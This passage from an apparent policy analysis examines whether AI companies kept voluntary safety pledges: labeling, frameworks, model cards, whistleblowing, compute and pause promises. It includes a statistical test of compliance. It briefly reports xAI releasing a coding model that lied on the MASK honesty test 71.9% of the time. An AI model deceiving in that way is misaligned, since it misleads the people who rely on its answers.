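The companies have mostly avoided explaining themselves in public. Google told The Washington Post that adoption "will take time and this work is ongoing". Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to the newspaper, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave Indicator background information, did not dispute its findings, and said labeling was a work in progress that would improve. That was partly true, since every platform except Instagram did better in the second test and Google had begun attaching metadata more consistently.

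Watermarks are harder for outsiders to test than labels because finding an invisible watermark requires a detector. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI had not made its detector for Sora videos public. The version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, so the same company could pass or fail depending on which version a tester chose. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. If a company watermarks its images but offers no working detector, it may have kept its promise, but the public can't confirm it.

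In December 2026, Instagram expanded its enforcement of AI labeling and made creators more responsible for labeling their AI images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). This could catch content that carries no metadata, but it depends on creators being honest.

Evidence from advertising is discouraging. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes a study in which Resemble AI checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells tools for detecting fakes, so it has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and some of the files it flagged were probably false alarms. It flagged about one file in 11, which means it checked roughly 37,000. A false alarm rate of 1% would account for fewer than 400 of the 3,379 flagged files, leaving about 3,000 AI-made files and still only two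 disclosures. Not every missing disclosure was a breach, however, because Meta's own rules on AI disclosure don't cover every ad.

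## Frontier developers: safety frameworks by a deadline and reports with each model

Checking whether signatories kept the central promise of the Seoul commitments takes little more than a web search, whereas finding out how often platforms label AI images takes hundreds of test posts. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Ten of the 16 original signatories had done so by about that date, though xAI's framework was only a draft.

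### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published three months after the Seoul summit, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had written their policies before they signed. The March 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed twelve companies, and an update that December listed the same twelve.

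The table combines METR's lists with evidence up to June 2026 from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). "On time" means that a framework existed by the summit, whatever it contained.

| Company | Signed | Delivery | Dates and latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | On time | First version 2023; version 3.0 in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | On time | First version 2023; version 2 in 2025 |
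| Google | May 2024 | On time | First version 2024; version 3.0 in 2025 |
| Naver | May 2024 | On time | 2024 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | On time | February 2025 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | On time | February 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | On time | February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | On time | February 2025; second version by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | On time | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Partial, then late | Draft February 2025; full version August 2025; latest version June 2026 |
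| IBM | May 2024 | Partial | Similar document by March 2025, not on METR's list |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | Partial | Similar document by March 2025, not on METR's list |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None | Still none in June 2026 |
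| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None | Still none in June 2026 |
| Magic | February 2025 | On time | 2024, before it signed |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | On time or a few weeks late | By March 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |
| 01.ai | February 2025 | None | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |

By METR's list, 63% of the original signatories delivered a framework, or 75% if IBM's and Samsung's documents count. METR describes those two documents in a footnote as similar to the others and written in response to the pledge, but leaves them out of its analysis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of all 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three from China. That matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

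The deadline probably mattered a lot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, and METR had listed all twelve by March. So at least seven frameworks appeared within about three months, around the pledge's deadline. METR added no new names to its list over the next nine months. By contrast, New Zealand's Charter gave its agencies no date for naming a contact, and some still hadn't named one almost four years later.

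The deadline seems to have had much less effect once it had passed. Only xAI is known to have turned an incomplete document into a full one afterwards. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework 16 months after the summit.

The pledge covers only frontier models, and few people would put Samsung's in that class, so some of these companies could argue that it barely applies to them. Several companies that published frameworks, such as Naver and Cohere, could argue the same. A company that thought it had no frontier models could also have said so in a one-page framework.

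Every company on METR's list that published a framework also signed the pledge, though Magic published its policy the year before it signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had no framework in June 2026. This is weak evidence that signing made a difference, because the companies that chose to sign may have been more willing to publish anyway.

### xAI's draft

xAI met the deadline with a document that Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes as largely placeholders. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. METR's excerpts from the draft support the description. They contain benchmarks that "could be used" to measure the model's safety, with no undertaking to use them.

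xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025, but it missed that date too. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still called the framework a draft and urged xAI to bring it up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The full version (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, six months after the summit and more than three months after the company's own deadline.

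xAI has kept the document up to date since then. xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December, which it says complies with the California law that now requires large developers to publish a framework. Another version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June.

Someone checking only in February 2025 could have recorded xAI's framework as delivered or as missing. "Partial" is the fairest verdict for that date, because the pledge called for a framework that shows how the company meets its commitments, and xAI's was a list of things it might do later.

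### Whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised

The Midas Project graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline. Ten had not fully met the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the 16 into six that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

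These grades reflect both whether a framework exists and whether it contains what the company promised. The ten failures include Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. Between four and six of the ten had no framework, depending on how one counts IBM and Samsung.

The second question can be answered separately because METR's comparison records which of the twelve frameworks contain the danger thresholds that the Seoul text (as reproduced by AGORA) calls for, and which include conditions for halting a model's deployment or development.

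| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| All three | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published the six frameworks with all three elements. All six companies are original signatories. Of the original group, 63% published a framework, but only 38% published one with all three elements. The Midas Project also found that six companies fully delivered, but they can't be the same six because it gave Meta a failing rating.

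METR's test is somewhat stricter than the pledge. METR looked for thresholds based on what a model can do, while the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting where people use it. Nvidia's framework, for example, sorts models by capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Nvidia could reasonably argue that this satisfies the pledge, although METR does not count it as a capability threshold.

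Other frameworks have thresholds that an outsider could hardly apply, although the Seoul text specifies that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". In METR's excerpts, G42's biological threshold is met when an AI's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", and some people would say that a search engine already meets it. Elsewhere in the framework, G42 gives the more specific example of helping someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, but two competent testers could still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

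Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low marks. They found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check later whether it had kept its word. Their criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed dangerous technology for decades, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Seoul pledge requires much less than these criteria, so a company could score low without breaking it.

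xAI's August 2025 framework had one of the few thresholds with a number. In Gallagher's account, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

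xAI's explanation would be more convincing if the framework had exempted coding models from the start. But it is also unclear how firmly the threshold bound the company. The framework outlines thresholds that xAI "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that December that it did not specify how a breach would lead to safeguards. Outsiders could at least see the problem, because xAI had published both the threshold and the score. A company with a vaguer threshold could have released the same model without anyone noticing a conflict.

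Some companies also built exceptions into their frameworks. In February 2025 Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that whether it adopted some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul text lets companies keep sensitive details private, but it makes no exception for safeguards that are commercially impractical or that competitors haven't adopted.

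### Late and missing model cards

Companies have to publish a safety framework only once and then keep it current. A model card, or system card, is due with every major release, so outsiders have many more chances to check whether companies keep their pledges. The White House signatories promised a report with each significant new model. The Seoul signatories affirmed a similar practice of reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Neither text sets a deadline in days for publishing these reports.

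The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. The company said that the first release was experimental, that it planned to publish a card when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

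Google is right that neither pledge required a model card on launch day. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defense, because the public could use the model and people need to know a model's limitations when they start using it. Google had also already done the testing, which takes the most work. A short provisional card would have taken little more, and the company could have added results as they came in.

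OpenAI gave a different reason when it released GPT-4.1 without a card in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. The scope clauses of both pledges may permit that omission. But the company decides for itself which models are frontier models, much as New Zealand's agencies decide which of their programs are algorithms.

xAI was slower than Google. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that the company's new flagship had come out with no safety documentation. xAI published a card in August, alongside its full framework. Grok 4 was the company's most capable model, so xAI could not have used OpenAI's argument.

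It can be hard to tell which model a model card covers, as a dispute from February 2026 shows. Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch.

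A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model, which would mean people used it for a week before its card was public. The timing fits but doesn't prove this, since a reasoning mode can improve a lot without a new model. Either way, if Google did run further evaluations, it could have published the results at launch.

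A card published on time can still lead to a dispute about whether the developer followed its framework. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 that was its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. In the introduction, OpenAI described activating the safeguards for that level, but much later in the card it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards in question only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Critics disagreed, and they could make their case only because OpenAI had published the card.

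Cards are much rarer for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, found that only four (13%) had their own system card. Not all of the missing cards are broken pledges, because many of the other agents run on a model that has a card and some of their makers never signed a pledge. But a card for the underlying model leaves out much of what matters about an agent, such as which accounts it can open and what it may do without asking. The Seoul signatories affirmed the practice of reporting on a "model or system", which arguably covers agents.

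### Whistleblowing policies and other cheap disclosures

A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. Large companies usually have one already, so publishing it takes little more than a legal review and a web page. Neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge includes this step, so a company that keeps its policy private has not broken them. But publication is a useful comparison because it shows what developers disclose when disclosure takes little work and nobody has set a deadline.

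OpenAI was the first to publish its whistleblowing policy. It had done so by July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute was urging Google DeepMind to do the same. By June 2026 Anthropic had also published its policy, but the other seven companies in the institute's index had not. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta, had made partial disclosures by sharing details in the institute's survey or publishing related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

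The table shows four disclosures that require little new work from a company that already has the policies. The third is a detailed public account of how a company wants its models to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec.

| Company | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy | Account of intended behavior | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
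| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Details only | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Details only | Promised | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No |

Five of the nine companies had published a framework, but each of the next two documents had been published by only two. The framework is probably the hardest of the three to write well, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. It was also the only one that several companies had jointly and publicly promised to publish by a set date.

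In the second version of its framework, Meta promises to publish a behavior specification that covers honesty, refusals and willingness to be shut down, and then to report how well its models follow it. Anyone will be able to check whether the specification exists, but Meta gives no date for it, so the company could delay for a long time without breaking its promise.

A published policy does not guarantee good treatment. The institute's reviewers gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates a report and checks that the system works. Those parts matter at least as much as a hotline number to an employee deciding whether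 to speak up.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping this pledge would cost far more than publishing a document. A new team called Superalignment would lead the work.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check this promise, even though its number and time period made it look easier to check than most of the White House commitments. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the public never knew what 20% amounted to. It also didn't define which work would count, and making a model follow instructions better is arguably work on both safety and the product.

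The 20% was also a share of a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the new total. And the promise had no yearly minimum. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to 5% a year, but OpenAI could have left nearly all of it to the last year without breaking the promise.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Other people familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never came close to providing 20%. These accounts are fairly strong evidence that the company was not on course to deliver, but they are not conclusive, because OpenAI moved the work to other teams and had three years left to provide the rest.

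It takes minutes to confirm that a safety framework is missing, but the evidence about OpenAI's computing power came from people who had left the company or spoke anonymously. OpenAI could have made its promise about computing power checkable at little extra cost by publishing a yearly figure and letting an auditor confirm it, although competitors might have learned from the figure how much computing power it had.

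### The 2026 index and the promises to pause

By the summer of 2026 the leading developers had expanded their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covered manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta had described its risks in more detail and added provisions on loss of control. But the reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to danger levels.

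The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, partly through a 35-question survey. The seven outside reviewers each graded the companies in the areas they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are informed opinions, and readers can't recalculate them from the evidence as they can Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume official documents are truthful. It therefore can't always tell apart a company with poor safety practices and one that discloses little about its good ones.

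The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are based on the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could be very open with the public and still do badly on both.

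Mistral objected that the index penalizes developers who release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. It also argued that openly available models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as those on controlling a model after release. But releasing weights doesn't explain the missing framework, because Meta published one in February 2025 while releasing the weights of its main models.

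The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. According to METR's excerpts, OpenAI's first version allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The second version requires models at the most dangerous level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. OpenAI made the judgment under both versions, but the first specified a score at which work had to stop. The index's reviewers also noted that the newer framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions.

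METR's table from December 2025 does not show this kind of change because yes-or-no indicators record only whether a condition exists, even if it has become easier to satisfy. The table still lists OpenAI as having conditions for halting both deployment and development, and the number of frameworks with such conditions rose during the year.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if a model reached a stated capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

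Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger would have forced a very damaging slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. The concern is still serious, because a company that runs the test and would be harmed by a bad result has a strong incentive to read an unclear result favorably. But Anthropic could also have relieved the pressure by using an outside evaluator, while keeping the promise.

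It is debatable whether these changes break the Seoul commitments. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as the science develops if the company publishes an update with its reasons, and Anthropic did explain its changes. But that clause concerns how companies meet their commitments. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A framework that only commits a company to consider stopping falls short of that promise.

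The index also reports support for a different kind of pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had each endorsed slowing or pausing development, but only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None had committed to pausing first. The proposals in the index did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so outsiders could not yet check whether anyone was keeping to them.

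## Does missing a cheap item predict wider noncompliance?

Outsiders can often find out in minutes whether a company offers a bug bounty for its AI, but they may never learn whether it would pause work on a dangerous model. If signatories that miss cheap items also tend to break bigger promises, outsiders could use the cheap items to decide whom to investigate. In the White House scores, companies that missed the bug bounty item failed 55% of the other items, while companies that delivered it failed 35%. But the pattern disappears among companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, so the bounty item may do little more than identify the leading developers.

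### A testable version of the claim

If missing the cheap item predicts wider noncompliance, signatories that missed it should be more likely to have failed some other item than signatories that delivered it. We can measure the strength of the link by dividing the share that failed another item among those that missed the cheap one by the share among those that delivered it. A ratio of 1 would mean that missing the cheap item doesn't predict failing another.

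Suppose 100 agencies promise to name a contact point and to publish a list of their algorithms. Ten never name a contact, and six of those ten publish no list either. Of the 90 that do name a contact, 27 publish no list.

| | Agencies | Published no list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named no contact | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Named a contact | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| All agencies | 100 | 33 | 33% |

The ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, so an agency without a contact is twice as likely to have no list.

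The example also shows why missing an item can be more informative than delivering it. An agency picked at random has a 33% chance of having no list. Learning that it has no contact raises this to 60%, but learning that it has one lowers it only to 30%, because almost every agency has one. Still, 27 of the 33 missing lists are at agencies that named a contact, so a checker who investigated only the agencies without one would overlook most of the missing lists.

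### The test on the White House scores

Wang and colleagues did not run this test, but anyone can run it on the scores they released. The bug bounty is a good predictor to try because it is cheap for a large firm and 8 of the 16 companies delivered it. A company counts as delivering if it earned either of the two bounty points, since the pledge called for one or the other. The outcome is the company's record on the remaining 28 indicators, because including the bounty points would make companies without a bounty do worse by definition.

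The eight companies that did not deliver were Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The table gives each group's failures on the other indicators, followed by the results under different choices about what to count.

| Comparison | Failures by companies that missed the bounty | Failures by companies that delivered it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 124 of 224 (55%) | 79 of 224 (35%) | 1.6 |
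| Without items that do not apply | 124 of 197 (63%) | 79 of 215 (37%) | 1.7 |
| Public reporting items only | 24 of 56 (43%) | 16 of 56 (29%) | 1.5 |
| Without Apple | 100 of 196 (51%) | 79 of 224 (35%) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI counted as a miss | 129 of 252 (51%) | 74 of 196 (38%) | 1.4 |
| Outside the Frontier Model Forum | 124 of 224 (55%) | 36 of 56 (64%) | 0.9 |

Removing the items that did not apply widens the gap, because the companies without a bounty had received 27 points for them by default and the others only nine. OpenAI's bounty reportedly excluded problems with its models, and counting the company as a miss for that reason narrows the gap.

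Scores from the same company tend to rise and fall together, so the 448 scores should be treated as a sample of 16 companies. Randomly splitting the companies into two groups of eight would produce a gap as wide as the one in the first row less than 5% of the time. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though 16 companies are too few to rule that out.

The companies without a bounty also did worse on each of the seven other commitments. The gap was widest for information sharing, where they failed 63% of the items and the companies with a bounty failed 31%. Part of that gap exists because Forum members automatically passed two of those items through their membership. Without those two items, the overall failure rates are 54% for companies without a bounty and 36% for those with one, almost the same as before.

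Other cheap items predict less well. Each row below leaves the item itself out of the outcome.

| Cheap item | Companies that missed it | Their failure rate on other items | Failure rate of the rest | Their failure rate without Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Eight, listed above | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| Report limitations | Apple, OpenAI, Palantir, Scale AI | 53% | 46% | 41% |
| Report appropriate uses | Adobe, Apple, Inflection, OpenAI | 56% | 45% | 46% |
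| Report inappropriate uses | Apple | 86% | 46% | No companies left |

All four comparisons point in the expected direction, but Apple missed all of these items and nearly everything else. Without Apple, the result for limitations reverses and the one for appropriate uses almost vanishes. Apple also signed much later than the others, so its zeros may not show a general disregard for the pledge. OpenAI is the clearest counterexample, since it missed the items on limitations and appropriate uses but only three of the remaining 28.

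Reporting only the bounty after testing all four items would exaggerate the link between missing an item and wider noncompliance. The bounty still deserves the most weight because it splits the companies evenly, while each of the other results depends on just four companies or one.

### What else could explain the gap

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum delivered a bounty, and they failed only 26% of the other items. Outside the Forum, only Adobe and Inflection delivered one, and they did worse on the other items than the eight companies that didn't. Delivering a bounty and belonging to the Forum overlap too closely in these data to separate their effects.

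If OpenAI is counted as a miss, it is the only Forum member without a bounty. It failed 18% of the other items, while the other five members failed 27%. The comparisons among members and among outsiders therefore both go against the claim. Each depends on one or two companies, so they don't refute the claim, but they remove most of the support the headline figures seemed to give it.

Forum membership could plausibly make a company more likely to deliver both the bounty and the harder items. Members develop the most capable models, so they attract more scrutiny and have more reason to employ staff to handle safety commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, the Forum has also published technical reports partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

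Company size matters far less in this sample than whether a company is a leading developer. Of the eight companies without a bounty, Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce have tens of thousands of employees each, while Cohere, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI are much smaller. Each group of four failed 62 of 112 items. Inflection is also small, but it had a bounty. Size could still matter in a larger sample.

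Disclosure is a more serious problem because both the grouping and the scores depend on what companies publish. A company that writes little about its bounty, as Cohere did, will probably write little about its red-teaming too. Two companies could therefore behave identically but fall into different groups and get very different scores.

The row for public reporting reduces this bias, since a company that publishes nothing has failed to keep that commitment. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, which suggests that some of the original difference came from companies not disclosing their internal conduct. But the bounty score still depends on disclosure. Outside the Forum, the result reverses again, with Adobe and Inflection failing 57% of the reporting items compared with 43% for the companies without a bounty.

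The same two researchers scored every indicator, so a good impression from one item might have influenced a borderline score on another and unintentionally strengthened the measured link. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but a new test could rule it out by having different people score the predictor and the outcome.

The scores also describe a single date, the end of 2024. They can show that failures occur together, but showing that missing the cheap item predicts other failures would require evidence that it was missed first.

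### Reasons for and against a link

The best reason to expect a link is that some organizations sign a pledge without making anyone responsible for it, so nobody sets up the mailbox or starts the difficult work. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment fits this explanation because it had not decided which team would handle its Charter work.

If this explanation is right, signatories should still deliver items that their staff would have completed without the pledge. The White House scores are consistent with that. All eight companies without a bounty described what their models could do, and seven listed inappropriate uses. Both disclosures serve commercial interests. The same companies failed 79% of the red-teaming items, which require deliberate planning and a detailed public account. Forum membership could also explain this difference, so the scores are weak support for the explanation.

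Another possibility is that someone is responsible but has little time or backing from senior managers. In that case a reminder should help, and the item should arrive late rather than never. The two Australian boards that published their AI statements a day after officials told them about the rule had not known about it, so their earlier failure to publish would have been a poor guide to how they managed AI.

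A company might also sign with no intention of complying. This is the most worrying explanation, but it explains a missed low-effort item rather poorly. Even a company that wanted only good publicity should want to deliver the easy, visible items and save its effort on the ones nobody can check.

The main reason to doubt a link is that the missed item may not have suited the signatory. An agency that uses no algorithms has little need for someone to answer questions about them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the White House pledge, which contained nearly the same promises for companies with very different businesses. They scored Palantir on a platform rather than a model of its own, so its lack of a bounty for model flaws may reflect the pledge's poor fit more than a lack of effort.

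A signatory may also have put its effort into harder tasks. IBM and Nvidia had no bounty for their AI but published results from adversarial testing, which Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Using bounties to predict which of these companies would publish such results would have given the wrong answer for all five. IBM and Nvidia could probably have done both, so this explanation is more plausible for a small agency.

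An outsider can often tell these explanations apart by asking the agency. If it names a contact, explains why the item doesn't apply, or gives a delivery date, someone there is dealing with the pledge. A reply that nobody has taken on the work yet is a much stronger reason for concern than the missing item alone.

### Why delivery can reveal less than failure

A clause in the rock band Van Halen's touring contract is the popular example of a small item that reveals larger failures. It required concert promoters to provide M&Ms backstage, with no brown ones. The singer, David Lee Roth, explained in his 1997 memoir, *Crazy from the Heat*, that this tested whether the promoter had read the contract, which also contained long technical requirements for a show with very heavy equipment. If Roth found brown M&Ms, the crew would check the whole production.

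Van Halen's 1982 contract rider, published by The Smoking Gun, does ban brown M&Ms, in a list of snacks. But the explanation that the ban tested whether promoters had read the contract comes from the band's singer, David Lee Roth, writing about 15 years later. He described a show in Colorado where he found brown M&Ms and the stage sank into the arena floor because the organizers had not checked the weight requirements. One case can't show how well brown M&Ms predicted stage errors. That would also require knowing how often promoters supplied the right M&Ms and still got the stage wrong.

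If the brown M&M test worked, it was because promoters didn't know it was a test. They had no reason to pick out the brown M&Ms unless they had read the contract and meant to follow it. Signatories of AI pledges, however, can see what will be checked, because trackers publish their items. A company can give one employee the tracker's list and finish the easy items in a week without changing how it develops its models. Similarly, developers kept their frameworks in place while weakening their promises to pause.

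Once signatories know that people are watching an item, delivering it mostly shows that they want a good score. Missing it becomes stronger evidence of wider noncompliance, because they had a warning and a reason to act. But fewer signatories miss it, so the item identifies fewer of those that are failing elsewhere.

Having a climate target also does little to distinguish the companies that will cut their emissions, because most large companies have one. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

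Missing an item is more informative than delivering it only when most signatories deliver it, as the White House scores show. Fifteen of the 16 companies listed inappropriate uses, and those 15 failed 46% of the other items, compared with 48% for all 16. Knowing that a company delivered that item therefore barely changes the estimate of its failure rate on the others. Only half of the companies delivered the bounty. The average failure rate on the other items was 45%, and having a bounty lowered the estimate by about as much as lacking one raised it.

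### Emissions targets that companies stopped mentioning

The closest test from outside AI concerns corporate targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The cheap item is publicly reporting whether the company met its target, which takes a sentence in an annual report, and the costly item is cutting the emissions.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They used data that firms had given to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. Of these firms, 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and 320 had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

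Among the 721 firms that disclosed an outcome, 12% had missed their targets. Jiang and colleagues used silent firms' own emissions data to calculate outcomes for those with absolute targets, which limit total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output, and found that 63% would have missed. Silent firms were therefore about five times as likely to have failed, a much stronger link than any in the White House scores.

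The ratio is only rough because the 63% covers absolute targets and the 12% covers targets of every kind. There is also evidence against treating silence as failure, since about 37% of the silent firms with absolute targets would have met them. As a group, the silent firms cut emissions by about as much as the successful ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that some of the silent firms dropped targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements, but it had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A company that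 sets a more ambitious target could still report on the old one.

Firms that wanted to avoid bad press also had good reason to stay quiet about their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. The media covered only three failures, all at firms that had acknowledged them, and none of the targets that disappeared.

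Closer oversight does not necessarily stop firms from going silent about their targets. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of the firms did so, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to admit missing it. They also suggest that firms in countries without such rules may report their successes less reliably.

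The climate evidence applies best to promises to publish test results, because a developer knows how its model performed before it decides what to release, just as the firms in the climate research knew their emissions. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described adversarial testing without giving the results, and this evidence makes it somewhat more reasonable to suspect that the results were unflattering. The evidence applies poorly to contact points, because an agency that names nobody is not concealing a bad result, so a ratio of five would be far too high there.

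### The Global Compact and Responsible Care

Two well-known studies of voluntary schemes are less direct tests, because they compare members with non-members rather than members that missed a cheap item with members that delivered it. But joining and the paperwork that followed took little effort, so the studies still help to show whether delivering a cheap item predicts better conduct.

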